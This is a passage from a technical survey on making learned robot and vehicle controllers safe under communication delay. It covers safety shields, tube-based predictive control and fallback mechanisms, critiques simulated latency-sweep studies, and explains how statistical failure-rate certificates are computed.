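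This method needs the current state, which a controller with delayed observations doesn't have. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats delay as imperfect information and computes shields for a worst-case delay. In its model, a car accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². Suppose the newest observation is one second old and shows the car at 10 m/s. If the car has coasted since then and brakes now, it will stop 35 m past the observed position, after 10 m of coasting and 25 m of braking. If it has been accelerating, it needs 47 m, and if it has been braking, only 25 m. The shield therefore has to keep the commands issued since the observation, as the augmented state does. *What's to Come is Still Unsure?* (Chen, Fränzle and colleagues) gives a small game that a controller can win under a delay of two steps only if it remembers earlier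 commands.

The stored commands determine where the car can be, but not where everyone else is. In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' model, a pedestrian can move 1 m in any direction in each half-second step. After three steps, the pedestrian could be up to 3 m from the last observed position, so the shield has to choose commands that are safe for every position within that distance.

Irregular delay causes less trouble here than in Louisell's loop. Chen and colleagues point out that a strategy designed for the maximum delay also works when messages arrive early or out of order, as long as the receiver can hold each one until it reaches the maximum age. The delay is then constant at the maximum.

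The calculation quickly gets harder as the delay increases. Converting the game directly into one without delay enlarges it exponentially, because the new game has to include every possible sequence of pending commands. Chen and colleagues reduce the work by solving the game for a delay of one step, discarding the states that are already lost, and moving on to two steps. Cano Córdoba and colleagues used this method for two cars approaching an intersection, a game with about 1.1 million combinations of positions and speeds. Computing the shield took 13 s for a delay of one step, 48 s for two and 167 s for three. If the time kept growing at this rate, ten steps would take about twelve days. Their steps lasted half a second, so three steps covered a delay of 1.5 s. A controller with 50 ms steps would need thirty steps to cover the same delay.

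Extra safety requirements also make the game larger. Cano and colleagues extended shields to limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They proved that a shield that limits the $k$-th derivative of position must store the last $k$ states, even before accounting for delay.

### Shields in a driving simulator

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) distinguishes pre-shields, which give the policy a list of permitted commands, from post-shields, which check the policy's command and replace it if it is unsafe. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the replacement. One favors commands that lead to states from which the controller could tolerate a longer delay, and the other favors commands that lead to states many steps away from any unsafe one. Both rules average over all the states the machine could currently be in, and they performed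 similarly.

The team tested post-shields of the second kind in CARLA, using the simulator's standard driving program, modified to drive recklessly. At the intersection, the shield had to prevent a collision however the other car braked or accelerated. The shielded car avoided a collision in every scenario the team tried, with varying positions and speeds. Longer delays made it brake earlier. They also made the shield switch on and off several times in one run, because it kept preparing for dangerous moves that the other car then didn't make.

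In the second test, the shield had to slow the car down for pedestrians near a crosswalk. The car never violated the safety rule, but the game occasionally reached a state in which the shield had no permitted command. This could not have happened if the game had matched CARLA perfectly. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute it to discretisation errors, because the game divides positions into steps of 2 m, whereas the simulated car moves continuously. They had tried to compensate by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking power. The proof therefore applied only to the game, and the evidence for safety in CARLA came from the test runs. The game would probably match a real car on a real road less closely than it matched CARLA.

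Staying safe under delay also reduces performance. In a simpler grid world, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child that chased it at random. Over 2,000 steps, the average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a three-step delay, and the number of shield interventions rose from about 91 to 122. A latency sweep of a shielded policy may therefore show no collisions at any delay, even as the machine becomes less useful.

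*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) uses a game that runs in continuous time instead of fixed steps and delays commands rather than observations. Following earlier work, it treats the two kinds of delay as equivalent. One of its examples shows how much a guarantee can depend on the machine model. A box on a conveyor belt spends 8 to 10 s at each of several stations, and a piston must kick it off the belt at the fourth. The command takes effect 13 or 22 s after the controller issues it. When the box arrives at the second station, it is certain to be at the fourth between 20 and 24 s later, so issuing the 22-second command then always works. If the box can instead spend 6 to 10 s at each station, no strategy is guaranteed to succeed.

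Larsen and Zimmermann also proved that no algorithm can solve all such games if the number of pending commands is unlimited. If the number is limited, an algorithm exists, but its running time is doubly exponential in the worst case. A loop that issues one command per control step has a limited number of pending commands if its action delay has a maximum.

### A guard that plans with a margin

Shields need a finite list of states and commands. For cars that steer and accelerate continuously, engineers can use model predictive control. The controller simulates the next few seconds with a model of the vehicle, picks the best plan, carries out the first part and then plans again. Tube-based predictive control adds a safety margin. It plans as if nothing will disturb the car, then uses feedback to keep the real car within a fixed distance of the plan. The set of allowed deviations is called the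 tube, and the planner keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

Suppose wind can push a car sideways by up to 0.1 m in each step and the feedback halves any existing deviation. The deviation then never exceeds 0.2 m, because half of 0.2 plus 0.1 is 0.2. The car stays within a band, called a tube, that extends 0.2 m to either side of its planned path, so a plan that keeps 0.2 m away from the kerb is safe. But if the newest observation is three steps old, the wind may have moved the car by 0.3 m without any correction, and the tube is too narrow. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving and Racing* (2022) warns that ignoring such a delay breaks the assumptions behind the tube and can make the car unstable.

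The controller in *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2021) uses the commands already in the buffer to predict where the car will be when the new plan takes effect, and starts planning from there. It widens the tube enough to cover the disturbances that can accumulate over the whole planning period, which must be at least as long as the delay. Its vehicle model includes the time the wheels need to turn to the commanded angle. The method can drive the car by itself or guard a learned controller trained without delay. As a guard, it follows the path proposed by the learned controller and corrects unsafe commands.

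The guarantee depends on how well the controller predicts its own computing time. An earlier method avoided this problem by always waiting for a full planning period, which makes the delay constant but the car slow to react. Kalaria and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit from recent computing times with a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter is based on normally distributed noise, so the real computing time can exceed the estimated limit, and then the proof no longer applies. Kalaria and colleagues also approximate the car's curved motion with a linear model at each step, and in the experiments they assume that the disturbance margin is large enough to cover the error.

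### Average loss when the delay is random

A machine can be stable and safe and still do its job badly. The dissertation *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) proves that the highest reward any policy can achieve falls as a constant delay gets longer. A fixed policy in a sweep doesn't have to follow this pattern, since it may do worse at delays shorter than those it was trained on.

Liotet also studies policies that learn to act under delay by imitating an expert that acts without delay. The dissertation derives upper and lower bounds on the reward such a policy loses under constant delay, and further bounds for random delay. Such bounds generally require smoothness, which means that a small change in the state or the command changes the reward and the next state only slightly. A small error in the policy's estimate of the current state then causes only a small error in its command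 and a small loss of reward.

Assuming smoothness is plausible for a car following a lane. The assumption fails where contact matters, because a gripper that closes 5 mm too far to the left may miss the object completely. To calculate such a bound, a developer would also need figures for the machine's smoothness and the distribution of its delays. Even a small average loss can come from rare, serious accidents.

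### What a learned controller on a real network can satisfy

The stability and safety guarantees require different knowledge:

| Guarantee | Machine | Delay | Lost messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay margin | Linear model with known gain | Constant, below the margin | Not covered |
| Stability under varying delay | Linear model with known gain | Limits on size and rate of change | Covered only if the growing age of the data stays within both limits |
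| Delay-resilient shield | All possible moves of the machine and its surroundings | Maximum number of steps | Covered if the number of consecutive losses has a limit |
| Tube-based guard | Vehicle model and largest disturbance | Estimated upper limit on computing time plus a fixed command delay | Not covered |

Shields and tubes work with whatever the neural network outputs, so the policy is not the main obstacle to using them. Nobody has to analyse its millions of parameters, and retraining it doesn't invalidate the proof. The stability results are less suitable for learned controllers because they apply to the whole loop, including the policy.

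For some tasks, engineers can realistically build a sufficiently cautious model of the machine. They can measure how hard a car brakes on wet asphalt and assume slightly weaker braking. It is much harder to list everything that might happen when a robot hand picks up a bag.

The delay limit is a greater problem because ordinary Wi-Fi and mobile networks don't guarantee one. Measuring the longest delay in a recording doesn't establish a limit either. The slowest command in Couto and colleagues' measurements took 234.6 ms to reach the car, but a longer recording might contain a slower one. A delay limit can account for lost messages only if the number of consecutive losses has a maximum, which it doesn't when a link fails completely. If each delivered message takes at most $\delta$ steps and at most $m$ messages in a row are lost, the newest data are never more than $\delta + m$ steps old.

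### Enforcing a limit with a fallback

The machine can enforce the limit itself, even if the network doesn't guarantee it. The developer chooses a maximum age $D$ for the data. As soon as the newest observation is older than $D$, the machine switches from the policy to a fallback, such as braking to a stop. The policy then never acts on data older than $D$, however bad the network is. The watchdog on Couto and colleagues' car is a simple version of this. The European Commission's expert group on AI also includes fallback mechanisms in its requirements for trustworthy AI, as Cano Córdoba notes, though not specifically for old data.

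This reply is sound if the fallback runs on the machine itself, since the network may be down, and has the true age of the data. The machine has to work out that age from message timestamps, allowing for the largest possible clock error. A timer that restarts with every message isn't enough, because a congested network can deliver a steady stream of messages that are all two seconds old.

Most importantly, the fallback must be safe from any state it might start in. Take a car at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s², with $D$ = 0.5 s. It may travel 7.5 m before the fallback starts and 22.5 m while braking, so the policy must always keep 30 m free ahead. A shield can enforce this distance by allowing a command only if the fallback would still work with no further messages. The guarantee then doesn't depend on how many messages are lost. A drone can't simply stop in the air, so its fallback needs working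 sensors and a controller on board.

A longer limit $D$ requires larger safety distances, but a shorter one triggers the fallback more often. On the miniature car, 5% of frames took more than 118.7 ms from camera to motor. If $D$ limited this total delay to 100 ms, the fallback would start at least once every three seconds on average at the car's 7.5 frames a second, unless the late frames came in clusters. Frequent switching can also make the loop unstable even when both controllers are stable on their own, much as Louisell's loop is stable at each constant delay but not when the delay varies.

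A proof with a fallback can guarantee, within the limits of its model, that a car won't hit anything, but not that the car will reach its destination. How often it stops on the way depends on the real network's delays and on how the policy recovers after each stop.

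## What simulated latency sweeps have found

Developers can run a latency sweep on almost any learned controller, including many that no proof covers, because they need only a policy, a simulator and a rule for generating delays. They don't need a guaranteed limit on the delay or a list of everything the controller's surroundings might do.

Simulated tests are also fast and safe. *Homeward* used roughly 300,000 simulated episodes to test robots with displaced cameras. At one minute per episode, a single physical robot would need about seven months of nonstop work to repeat them. In *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging under Stochastic Communication Latency*, Tabrizian, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a conventional controller that crashed in about one of every six simulated merges, a test nobody could safely run on a real highway.

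Simulation also lets developers change the delay and nothing else. On a real road, heavy rain may slow the radio link, blur the camera image and make the asphalt slippery at the same time, so a crash in the rain is weak evidence about the effect of delay. In a simulator, developers can run the same merge twice with identical traffic and random numbers, once without delay and once with 200 ms of delay. If only the delayed run ends in a crash, the delay caused it. This comparison requires a run without delay, which some studies lack.

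### Merging with traffic data up to two seconds old

Tabrizian and colleagues' controller, DAROM, steers a car from an on-ramp onto a highway. The car has no sensors for detecting other vehicles. A roadside unit, which combines cameras or radar with a computer, tracks the traffic and radios the vehicles' positions and speeds to the car, where they arrive after a random delay. The car knows its own position and speed without delay, and its commands take effect at once, so it only has to estimate where the other vehicles are now.

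The policy receives the augmented state, in which DAROM replaces every command older than the traffic data with zero. If the data are three steps old, only the last three commands remain, so the network doesn't have to learn which ones to ignore. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with memory, reads the commands in order and summarises them. Another network combines this summary with the traffic data and their age. The team trained the whole policy with Soft Actor-Critic for seven million steps.

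A separate safety controller checks each command. From the speed $v$ at which the car is closing in on another vehicle and the available braking $b$, it calculates a stopping distance:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

If the gap is smaller than the stopping distance plus a fixed margin, the safety controller overrides the policy, for example by braking as hard as possible. At a closing speed of 5 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 2.5 m. The formula doesn't account for old data. If the gap measurement is one second old and the vehicles have kept closing at 5 m/s, the true gap is 5 m smaller than the measured one. The paper doesn't specify whether the safety controller uses the delayed gap or the true one from the simulator, but a real car without its own traffic sensors would have only the delayed one.

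The team tested DAROM in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The traffic volumes and preferred speeds came from NGSIM, a set of recordings of real traffic that includes US Highway 101. Some of the simulated drivers follow the car in front by as little as 0.1 s and ignore the simulator's safety rules. In the densest traffic, with about 1,400 vehicles per hour in each lane, the controllers achieved these results:

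| Controller | Success | Collisions | No merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 83.1% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| DRL-ORMOC, an earlier learned controller | 90.1% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| Augmented state without DAROM's encoder | 97.4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| DAROM without the safety controller | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| DAROM | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

(The paper's text gives 2.46% as the collision rate of the version without the encoder, but according to its results table this is the share of episodes without a merge.)

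Model predictive control and DRL-ORMOC treat old traffic data as if they were current. DAROM without its encoder has the same information as the full version and comes within 2.4 percentage points of it. This suggests that DAROM's advantage over the two older controllers comes more from its inputs than from the encoder. The study has no run without delay, so it is unclear how much of the advantage is related to delay. Model predictive control, for example, crashed in 16.3% to 16.7% of episodes across light, medium and dense traffic, and it may crash nearly as often with current data.

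Tabrizian and colleagues also removed parts of the policy's input. With only the delayed traffic data, the policy succeeded in 41% of episodes. With either the data's age or the commands added, but not both, it crashed every time. They conclude that the policy needs both, but it is likelier that training failed, because a policy can learn to ignore an input, so extra information shouldn't reduce success from 41% to zero. The paper notes that two of the reduced versions never converged. The experiment shows how fragile this kind of training can be, but it is weak evidence about which information a policy needs to drive under delay.

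Other results also suggest that training runs differed widely. With a plain feed-forward network instead of the GRU, DAROM succeeded in 99.6% of episodes in light traffic but in none in dense traffic, where the car practically stood still. Without its safety controller, the GRU version crashed less often in dense traffic (2.4%) than in light (8.2%) or medium traffic (14.8%). Neither delay nor traffic density readily explains this pattern. The team repeated its 500 test episodes with three random seeds, the starting values for the simulator's random numbers, but the paper doesn't state whether the team trained more than one policy of each kind.

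### What "up to two seconds" means here

In all of these experiments, the delay was uniformly distributed between 0 and 20 control steps of 0.1 s, in both training and testing. The paper doesn't report separate results for short and long delays. The 99.8% is therefore an average over delays from the range used in training, and the test is equivalent to one condition in a sweep.

The data were probably much fresher than the range suggests. In the paper's worked example, every message has its own delay and the car keeps the newest data received so far. With independent delays, a message from $j$ steps ago is still on its way with a probability of $(20-j)/21$. The newest data are older than $k$ steps only if none of the messages from the last $k+1$ steps has arrived:

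$$P(\omega > k) = \prod_{j=0}^{k} \frac{20-j}{21}$$

According to this formula, the data are 0.44 s old on average and more than 1 s old in only about 2% of control steps. If the simulator instead drew the age itself from the full range at every step, the average would be 1 s, but the age would jump in ways no real receiver would produce. In either case, the result does not show 99.8% success with two-second-old data.

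Tabrizian and colleagues leave packet loss to future work. Their random delays reproduce part of its effect, because a message that arrives after a newer one is as useless as a lost one. But the delays don't reproduce long outages, because the formula practically never produces more than 1.5 s without fresh data, and a real radio link can fail for longer. Tabrizian and colleagues also list sensor noise, missed vehicles and delays whose distribution changes over time as possible causes of a sim-to-real gap.

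Real delays may also be far shorter than the simulated ones. The paper cites field experiments in which roadside units typically delivered processed data within about 100 ms even under worst-case conditions, while DAROM's range extends to about 2 seconds. A policy that merges safely with this mix of delays will probably also do so at 100 ms, but the study doesn't report a success rate at that delay.

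### Policies that never practised with delay

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with a wider range of tests. It covers 273 test conditions, including changes in gravity, friction, sensor noise and delay, and compares 17 robust reinforcement learning algorithms, which aim to keep a policy working when conditions differ from those in training. None of the algorithms explicitly targets delay, and on the standard tasks the team trained the policies without it. The delay results therefore show how badly delay affects a policy that isn't prepared for it.

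The benchmark has a separate mechanism for each of three timing problems:

- For observation delay, the simulator keeps a history of time-stamped observations and gives the policy the one from the chosen number of milliseconds ago. If that moment falls between two observations, it interpolates. With 8 ms steps and a delay of 2 ms, the policy receives three quarters of the current observation plus one quarter of the previous one.
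- For action delay, commands wait in a queue for a whole number of control steps.
- For variation of the control period, the simulator adds a random time to each step, and the machine keeps carrying out the same command until the step ends. The policy then acts on current data but makes decisions less often.

Developers can apply these mechanisms one at a time or together. Most of the delay tests use Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 8 ms control steps. They include observation delays of up to 16 ms and action delays of up to one step. Among the algorithms that learn by interacting with a simulator, DR-SAC performed best under delay, although its domain randomisation varies gravity, body proportions and motor strength, not delay. Chen and colleagues conclude more generally that the type of change an algorithm is designed to handle doesn't reliably predict where it performs best.

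Another test exposed Hopper to about six disturbances modelled on those used to train a real humanoid robot, including altered friction and mass, pushes, and an action delay of one or two steps (8 to 16 ms). The delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues explain that a robot balancing on one leg falls over when its commands come late, rather than just moving more slowly. Couto and colleagues' miniature car, by contrast, stayed on its simulated routes with camera delays of up to 300 ms. A delay in milliseconds is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fast the machine becomes unstable.

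All the disturbances together lowered performance more than any single one, and the two algorithms in this test fell below half their normal score. Testing delay alone can identify its effect, but it overestimates how well a robot will perform when it also has worn motors and gets pushed.

The benchmark also includes a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that takes a new command every 20 ms. With action delays of 20 to 80 ms, the two policies with the highest overall scores kept it upright for 20 s in only about a quarter of episodes. The overall score averages five conditions outside the training ranges, and apparently only one of them is a delay, so a policy can rank first and still fall when its commands are late. Some of the algorithms trained with delays of 20 to 60 ms, so 80 ms is beyond their training range. But the survival rate pools all the delays, so it doesn't show whether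 the robot fell mainly at 80 ms.

Two policies controlling a robot arm both opened a drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but one stayed within its safety budget for joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none. Only two of the fourteen test conditions were delays, but a latency sweep that measures success alone could miss the same kind of difference.

Chen and colleagues used real measurements to help choose the delays for a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. They found an execution delay of 83 ms in the robot's logs and made it the second of four test levels, so the sweep includes one shorter delay and two longer ones. However, the score measures how closely the simulated joints follow a recorded demonstration, and a robot can follow it closely and still fail to insert the battery.

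### One delay, two tests

*Homeward* shows how much the effect of a delay depends on what the robot does during it. The method redraws images from a displaced camera as they would look from its original position, so that an existing vision-language-action model can still work. Redrawing takes about 0.21 s per model query, but the simulator pauses while it happens, so the main results don't include the delay. The team therefore added a delay of 0.25 s, or five control steps, in two ways.

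In one test, the robot held its pose for five steps after each query and then carried out the new commands. In the other, the robot kept moving, but the model received images and joint positions from five steps earlier. Both tests used redrawn images and two sets of simulated tasks, with about 400 camera positions in each set. With the pause, success rates changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 percentage points. With old observations, they fell by 38 to 70 points. One model succeeded in 78.3% of episodes without delay, 77.3% with the pause and 26.5% with old observations. The loss of 15 to 48 points mentioned earlier is for models without redrawn images. It is smaller partly because the displaced camera had already lowered many of their success rates.

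A table could list both tests as "250 ms". A developer who saw only the results with the pause would conclude that the delay hardly matters, which might be true for a robot that really does stop and wait. The pause was also an easy test, because the extra steps didn't count towards the time limit and standing still does little harm unless something else moves, like Wang and colleagues' conveyor belt. The large losses came from models without any compensation for delay, so they aren't evidence against a policy that has learned to allow for commands already under way.

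### When practice with delay doesn't help

Training with delay doesn't always make a policy more robust. In an early study, *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Missile Autopilot Design*, Cortez, Peter and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated autopilot to follow commanded accelerations with control steps of 1 ms. Their best policy met all its performance targets without delay. They then trained it further with a random delay that stayed constant within each episode, trying upper limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 ms.

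Training converged only with delays of up to 5 ms. The team tested the resulting policy against the original at delays from 0 to 40 ms. The retrained policy reduced overshoot in 25% of comparisons and never reduced the largest tracking error. Even without delay, it followed commands less accurately than the original. The same procedure worked for errors in the estimated speed and altitude and in the aerodynamic model, where the retrained policies beat the original in most comparisons.

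Cortez and colleagues conclude that their training against latency failed, but their result doesn't show that such training is useless. The policy may have lacked an augmented state, since they don't mention giving it the delay or its own past commands. Most of the tested delays were also longer than any in training. Chance may have played a part too, since training converged with delays of up to 5 ms but, oddly, not with delays of up to 1 or 3 ms. When the team repeated the original training nine times without delay, none of the policies met all the targets. A single retrained policy is therefore little evidence about the method, whether it does well or badly.

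### What a sweep has to report

Alves Neto writes in the introduction to his survey that work on reinforcement learning under delay is spread over many applications and often relies on different assumptions and evaluation protocols. This makes the methods hard to compare, and he lists standardised benchmarks among the open problems. Benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning have not filled the gap. In Chen and colleagues' comparison with six related libraries and benchmarks, only one of the six tests latency. The studies in this section differ in almost every respect that matters:

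| Study | Delay in the test | What is late | Test delays outside the training range | Trained policies per method | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabrizian and colleagues | Random, 0–2,000 ms | Data about other cars | None | Not stated | 1,500 |
| Chen and colleagues, Hopper alone with delay | Fixed or random, up to 16 ms | Observations or commands | All | 5 | 20 per policy |
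| Chen and colleagues, humanoid | 20–80 ms | Commands | 80 ms, or all for policies trained without delay | 3 | 128 |
| *Homeward* | Fixed, 250 ms | Observations, or the robot pauses | All | 1 | About 400 |
| Cortez and colleagues | Fixed within each episode, 0–40 ms | Not stated | Above 5 ms | 1 | Not stated |

A common set of delays would not solve the problem, because 100 ms is trivial for a slow miniature car and far too long for a hopping robot. It would be more useful for every study to report the same facts about its test:

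- **Delay process.** The report should state whether the delay is constant, changes between episodes or changes with every message, how it is distributed, and whether messages can get lost. It should also give the ages of the data that the policy actually received, which in DAROM's case may average less than half a second. Rows with constant delays can't reveal a loop that becomes unstable only when the delay varies, as Louisell's does.
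- **Timing semantics.** Readers need to know which data or commands are late, what the machine does in the meantime, and whether the waiting time counts towards the time limit.
- **Held-out delays.** Developers should give the training range and test some delays that they left out of it. If they omit 80 to 120 ms from training, a test at 100 ms shows whether the policy can interpolate, while a test beyond the longest training delay shows how it fails. A row without delay is necessary to separate the effect of delay from other weaknesses.
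- **Seeds.** The number of independently trained policies should appear separately from the number of random seeds in the test. Testing one policy with three seeds gives no information about how the next training run will turn out.
- **Episodes.** Each delay needs its own number of episodes, successes and safety violations. An average over all delays can hide a policy that fails at the longest one.

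## How safety is scored across delays and turned into a statistical certificate

If a sweep reports the number of failures at each delay separately, a tester can calculate an upper bound on the failure probability for each delay at a stated confidence. This bound is a statistical certificate. Its meaning depends on what counts as a failure, and the score that most safe reinforcement learning uses in training is a poor way to define one.

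### Why average cost hides bad episodes

Most of these methods treat the task as a constrained Markov decision process and keep the expected safety cost per episode under a limit $d$. The common Lagrangian method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda$ and updates the weight after each batch of episodes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\big)$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. When the average is above the limit, the weight grows and the policy becomes more cautious. When the average is below the limit, the weight shrinks, even if one episode in a hundred had a very high cost.

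A limit on the average cost still limits the share of high-cost episodes. Since cost can't be negative, if the average is $\bar{C}$, at most a fraction $\bar{C}/B$ of episodes can reach a cost of $B$. For example, if the average is 25, at most a quarter of episodes can reach a cost of 100.

In *CORE-RL* (2026), GS, Ravi and colleagues report both average costs and violation rates for three simulated robots. They trained each policy with the Lagrangian method and a limit of 25, then tested it with a safety budget of 100. Each row covers 10,000 episodes without noise or delay:

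| Robot | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 29.7 | 0.0% |
| Simple point robot among hazards | 29.3 | 2.1% |
| Car among hazards | 28.9 | 3.0% |

The car has the lowest average cost and the highest violation rate. With noise on its sensors, its average cost rose to 37.4, still far below 100, but 14.2% of episodes exceeded the budget.

Violation rates also have weaknesses. They count an episode with a cost of 101 the same as one with a cost of 1,000, and they depend heavily on the budget. GS and colleagues recalculated their certificates for several budgets. For the four-legged robot under small disturbances, the upper bound on the failure rate averaged 80% with a budget of 25, 38% with 50 and 3% with 100. A tester who sets the budget after seeing such results can pick one that gives the result they want, so testers should set it beforehand.

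Trying larger budgets also gives a rough idea of how severe the violations are. For the car under the same kind of disturbance, raising the budget from 100 to 250 lowered the average bound from 5.2% to 2.3%, so most of its violations were moderate. Raising the budget to 1,000 lowered the bound only to 1.9%.

### Counting missed tasks and safety violations together

GS and colleagues designed their test for customers who buy a policy without access to its inner workings. One of their examples is a telecom operator that buys software for controlling radio antennas from several vendors. The operator can send the policy a state and receive a command, but can't inspect the network or its training. The test has five steps:

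1. The customer defines when the task counts as complete and sets the safety budget.
2. At each test setting, such as a particular delay, the customer runs 10,000 simulated episodes with independent starting states and noise.
3. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses the task, exceeds the budget or does both.
4. The customer calculates an upper bound on the failure probability at each setting, with 90% confidence for all settings together.
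5. A setting passes if its bound is at most 5%. The settings that pass make up the policy's operational design domain, the conditions under which the customer considers it fit to operate.

The third step prevents a policy from looking safe because it does very little. One car used a policy trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores safety cost. Without noise, this car never missed its task but exceeded the budget in 19.5% of episodes. With sensor noise of 10% of each input's range, it exceeded the budget in only 13.8% of episodes, which would have looked like an improvement if only safety had been tested. But the car now missed its task in 80.7% of episodes, and in 83.7% it missed its task, exceeded the budget, or both.

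The effect was even stronger for a four-legged robot trained with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), another algorithm that ignores cost. It went over budget in 99.8% of episodes without noise and in none with 5% sensor noise. With the noise, the robot could barely run, so it stayed under the speed limit but failed its task in 93.6% of episodes.

### From a failure count to an upper bound

A policy that fails in $k$ of $N$ test episodes may have been lucky, so its true failure probability could be higher than $k/N$. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the probability $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur with a probability of only $\delta$:

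$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{N-i} = \delta$$

If the true failure probability were higher than this $p$, seeing so few failures would be even less likely. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound has 90% confidence, so at most one in ten such tests gives a bound below the true value. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any number of episodes, whereas common normal approximations can be badly wrong when failures are very rare.

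The certificate requires independent episodes with the same failure probability. A simulator can provide them by starting each episode afresh. This is harder on a real network, because ten runs during the same congested minute give less evidence than ten runs on different days.

A sweep produces a separate bound for every setting, and any of them could be too low. If 12 bounds each had a 10% chance of error and the errors were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one was wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error probability $\delta$ by the number of settings, which gives 0.1/12 ≈ 0.0083 for each. The chance that any of the 12 is wrong is then at most 10%, whether or not the errors are independent.

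The correction covers only the settings tested. GS and colleagues tested delays of zero, one, two and five steps, so their joint certificate doesn't include three or four. A tester could instead draw a random delay from zero to five steps for each episode and calculate a single bound, but that bound would apply only to the average failure rate over the range.

### A policy that passed with delay and failed without it

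The team tested action delay only on the car, using four policies trained without delay. Two of them came from PPO and TRPO, and the other two from Lagrangian versions of these algorithms. The following failure rates include missed tasks and safety violations:

| Policy | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.5% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| TRPO | 19.7% | 17.8% | 15.4% | 13.3% |
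| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.7% | 17.6% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Upper bound for TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.1% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.7% |

(These results are without action noise. The team also tested two levels of it at each delay, which made 12 settings, but the noise hardly mattered.)

The PPO and TRPO cars failed less often as the delay increased. They never missed their task at these delays, so the whole decline came from fewer safety violations. A delayed car may cover less ground and meet fewer hazards, but the study doesn't test this. For the PPO-Lagrangian car, a one-step delay raised missed tasks from 10.1% to 14.3% but hardly changed safety violations.

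The main text of *CORE-RL* describes the TRPO-Lagrangian policy as unreliable under delay. In the appendix results, however, the policy passed in seven of the 12 settings, including all six with a delay of two or five steps, and failed in all three without delay.

The policy's failure rate is so close to the 5% limit that small differences can decide whether it passes. Without delay or noise, the upper bound on that rate was 5.13%. Without the Bonferroni correction, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. Pooled over the three noise levels, the failure rate fell from 4.7% without delay to 4.1% at five steps. That drop is probably not due to chance, but it is too small to matter much in practice.

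The same policy's average reward also fell by 20%, from 23.4 without delay to 18.6 with a five-step delay. The failure rate doesn't reflect this loss because it measures only whether each episode was completed.

GS and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the average reward as well, using Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\mu \ge \bar{R} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the true average, $\bar{R}$ the measured one, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest rewards an episode can have. For the car without delay, the measured average is 23.4 and the lower bound is −286. A gap this wide means the team assumed a range of about 20,000 between the worst and best possible episodes. With that range, narrowing the gap to one point would take almost a billion episodes. If a range of 100 could be justified, the existing 10,000 episodes would give a gap of about 1.5 points. A similar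 gap matters much less for the four-legged robot, whose average reward was 2,863.

The team trained only one policy for each algorithm and robot, with a single random seed. This doesn't matter to a customer, because the certificate applies to the specific policy delivered. But it makes the results weak evidence that TRPO-Lagrangian generally handles delay better than PPO.

### How many episodes a certificate needs

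If no episode fails, the Clopper–Pearson equation reduces to $(1-p)^N = \delta$. To certify a failure rate of at most $p^*$, a tester therefore needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p^*)}$$

episodes. For 5% at 90% confidence, this gives 44.9, so 45 episodes are enough. For 12 settings together, $\delta$ falls to 0.1/12 and each setting needs 94 episodes, or 1,128 in total.

| Certified failure rate | Episodes for one setting | Episodes per setting for 12 settings |
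|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 94 |
| 1% | 230 | 477 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,786 |

Testing 12 settings together only about doubles the episodes needed per setting, but cutting the certified failure rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many episodes. A 5% failure rate would be far too high for a car, which makes many trips. Certifying a rate acceptable on public roads requires so many episodes that running them is feasible only in simulation.

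Certification also takes more episodes when some of them fail. According to GS and colleagues, a 5% certificate for one setting takes 77 episodes if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail.

They suggest saving effort by starting with few episodes and adding more only if a pass still seems possible. However, applying the ordinary bound after every extension raises the chance of passing an unsafe policy. Suppose a tester checks after 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes, the minimum numbers needed to pass with zero, one, two and three failures, and stops at the first pass. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would then pass about 20% of the time instead of 10%. The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of episodes in advance or dividing $\delta$ among the planned checks.

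### The gap between simulated and real failure rates

All of these calculations concern the simulator. GS and colleagues write in their conclusion that their method still needs testing in a real deployment. A simulated certificate bounds the real failure rate only under the transfer assumption, which is that the real machine fails no more often than the bound from simulation allows. A short derivation shows how high the real failure rate could be without this assumption.

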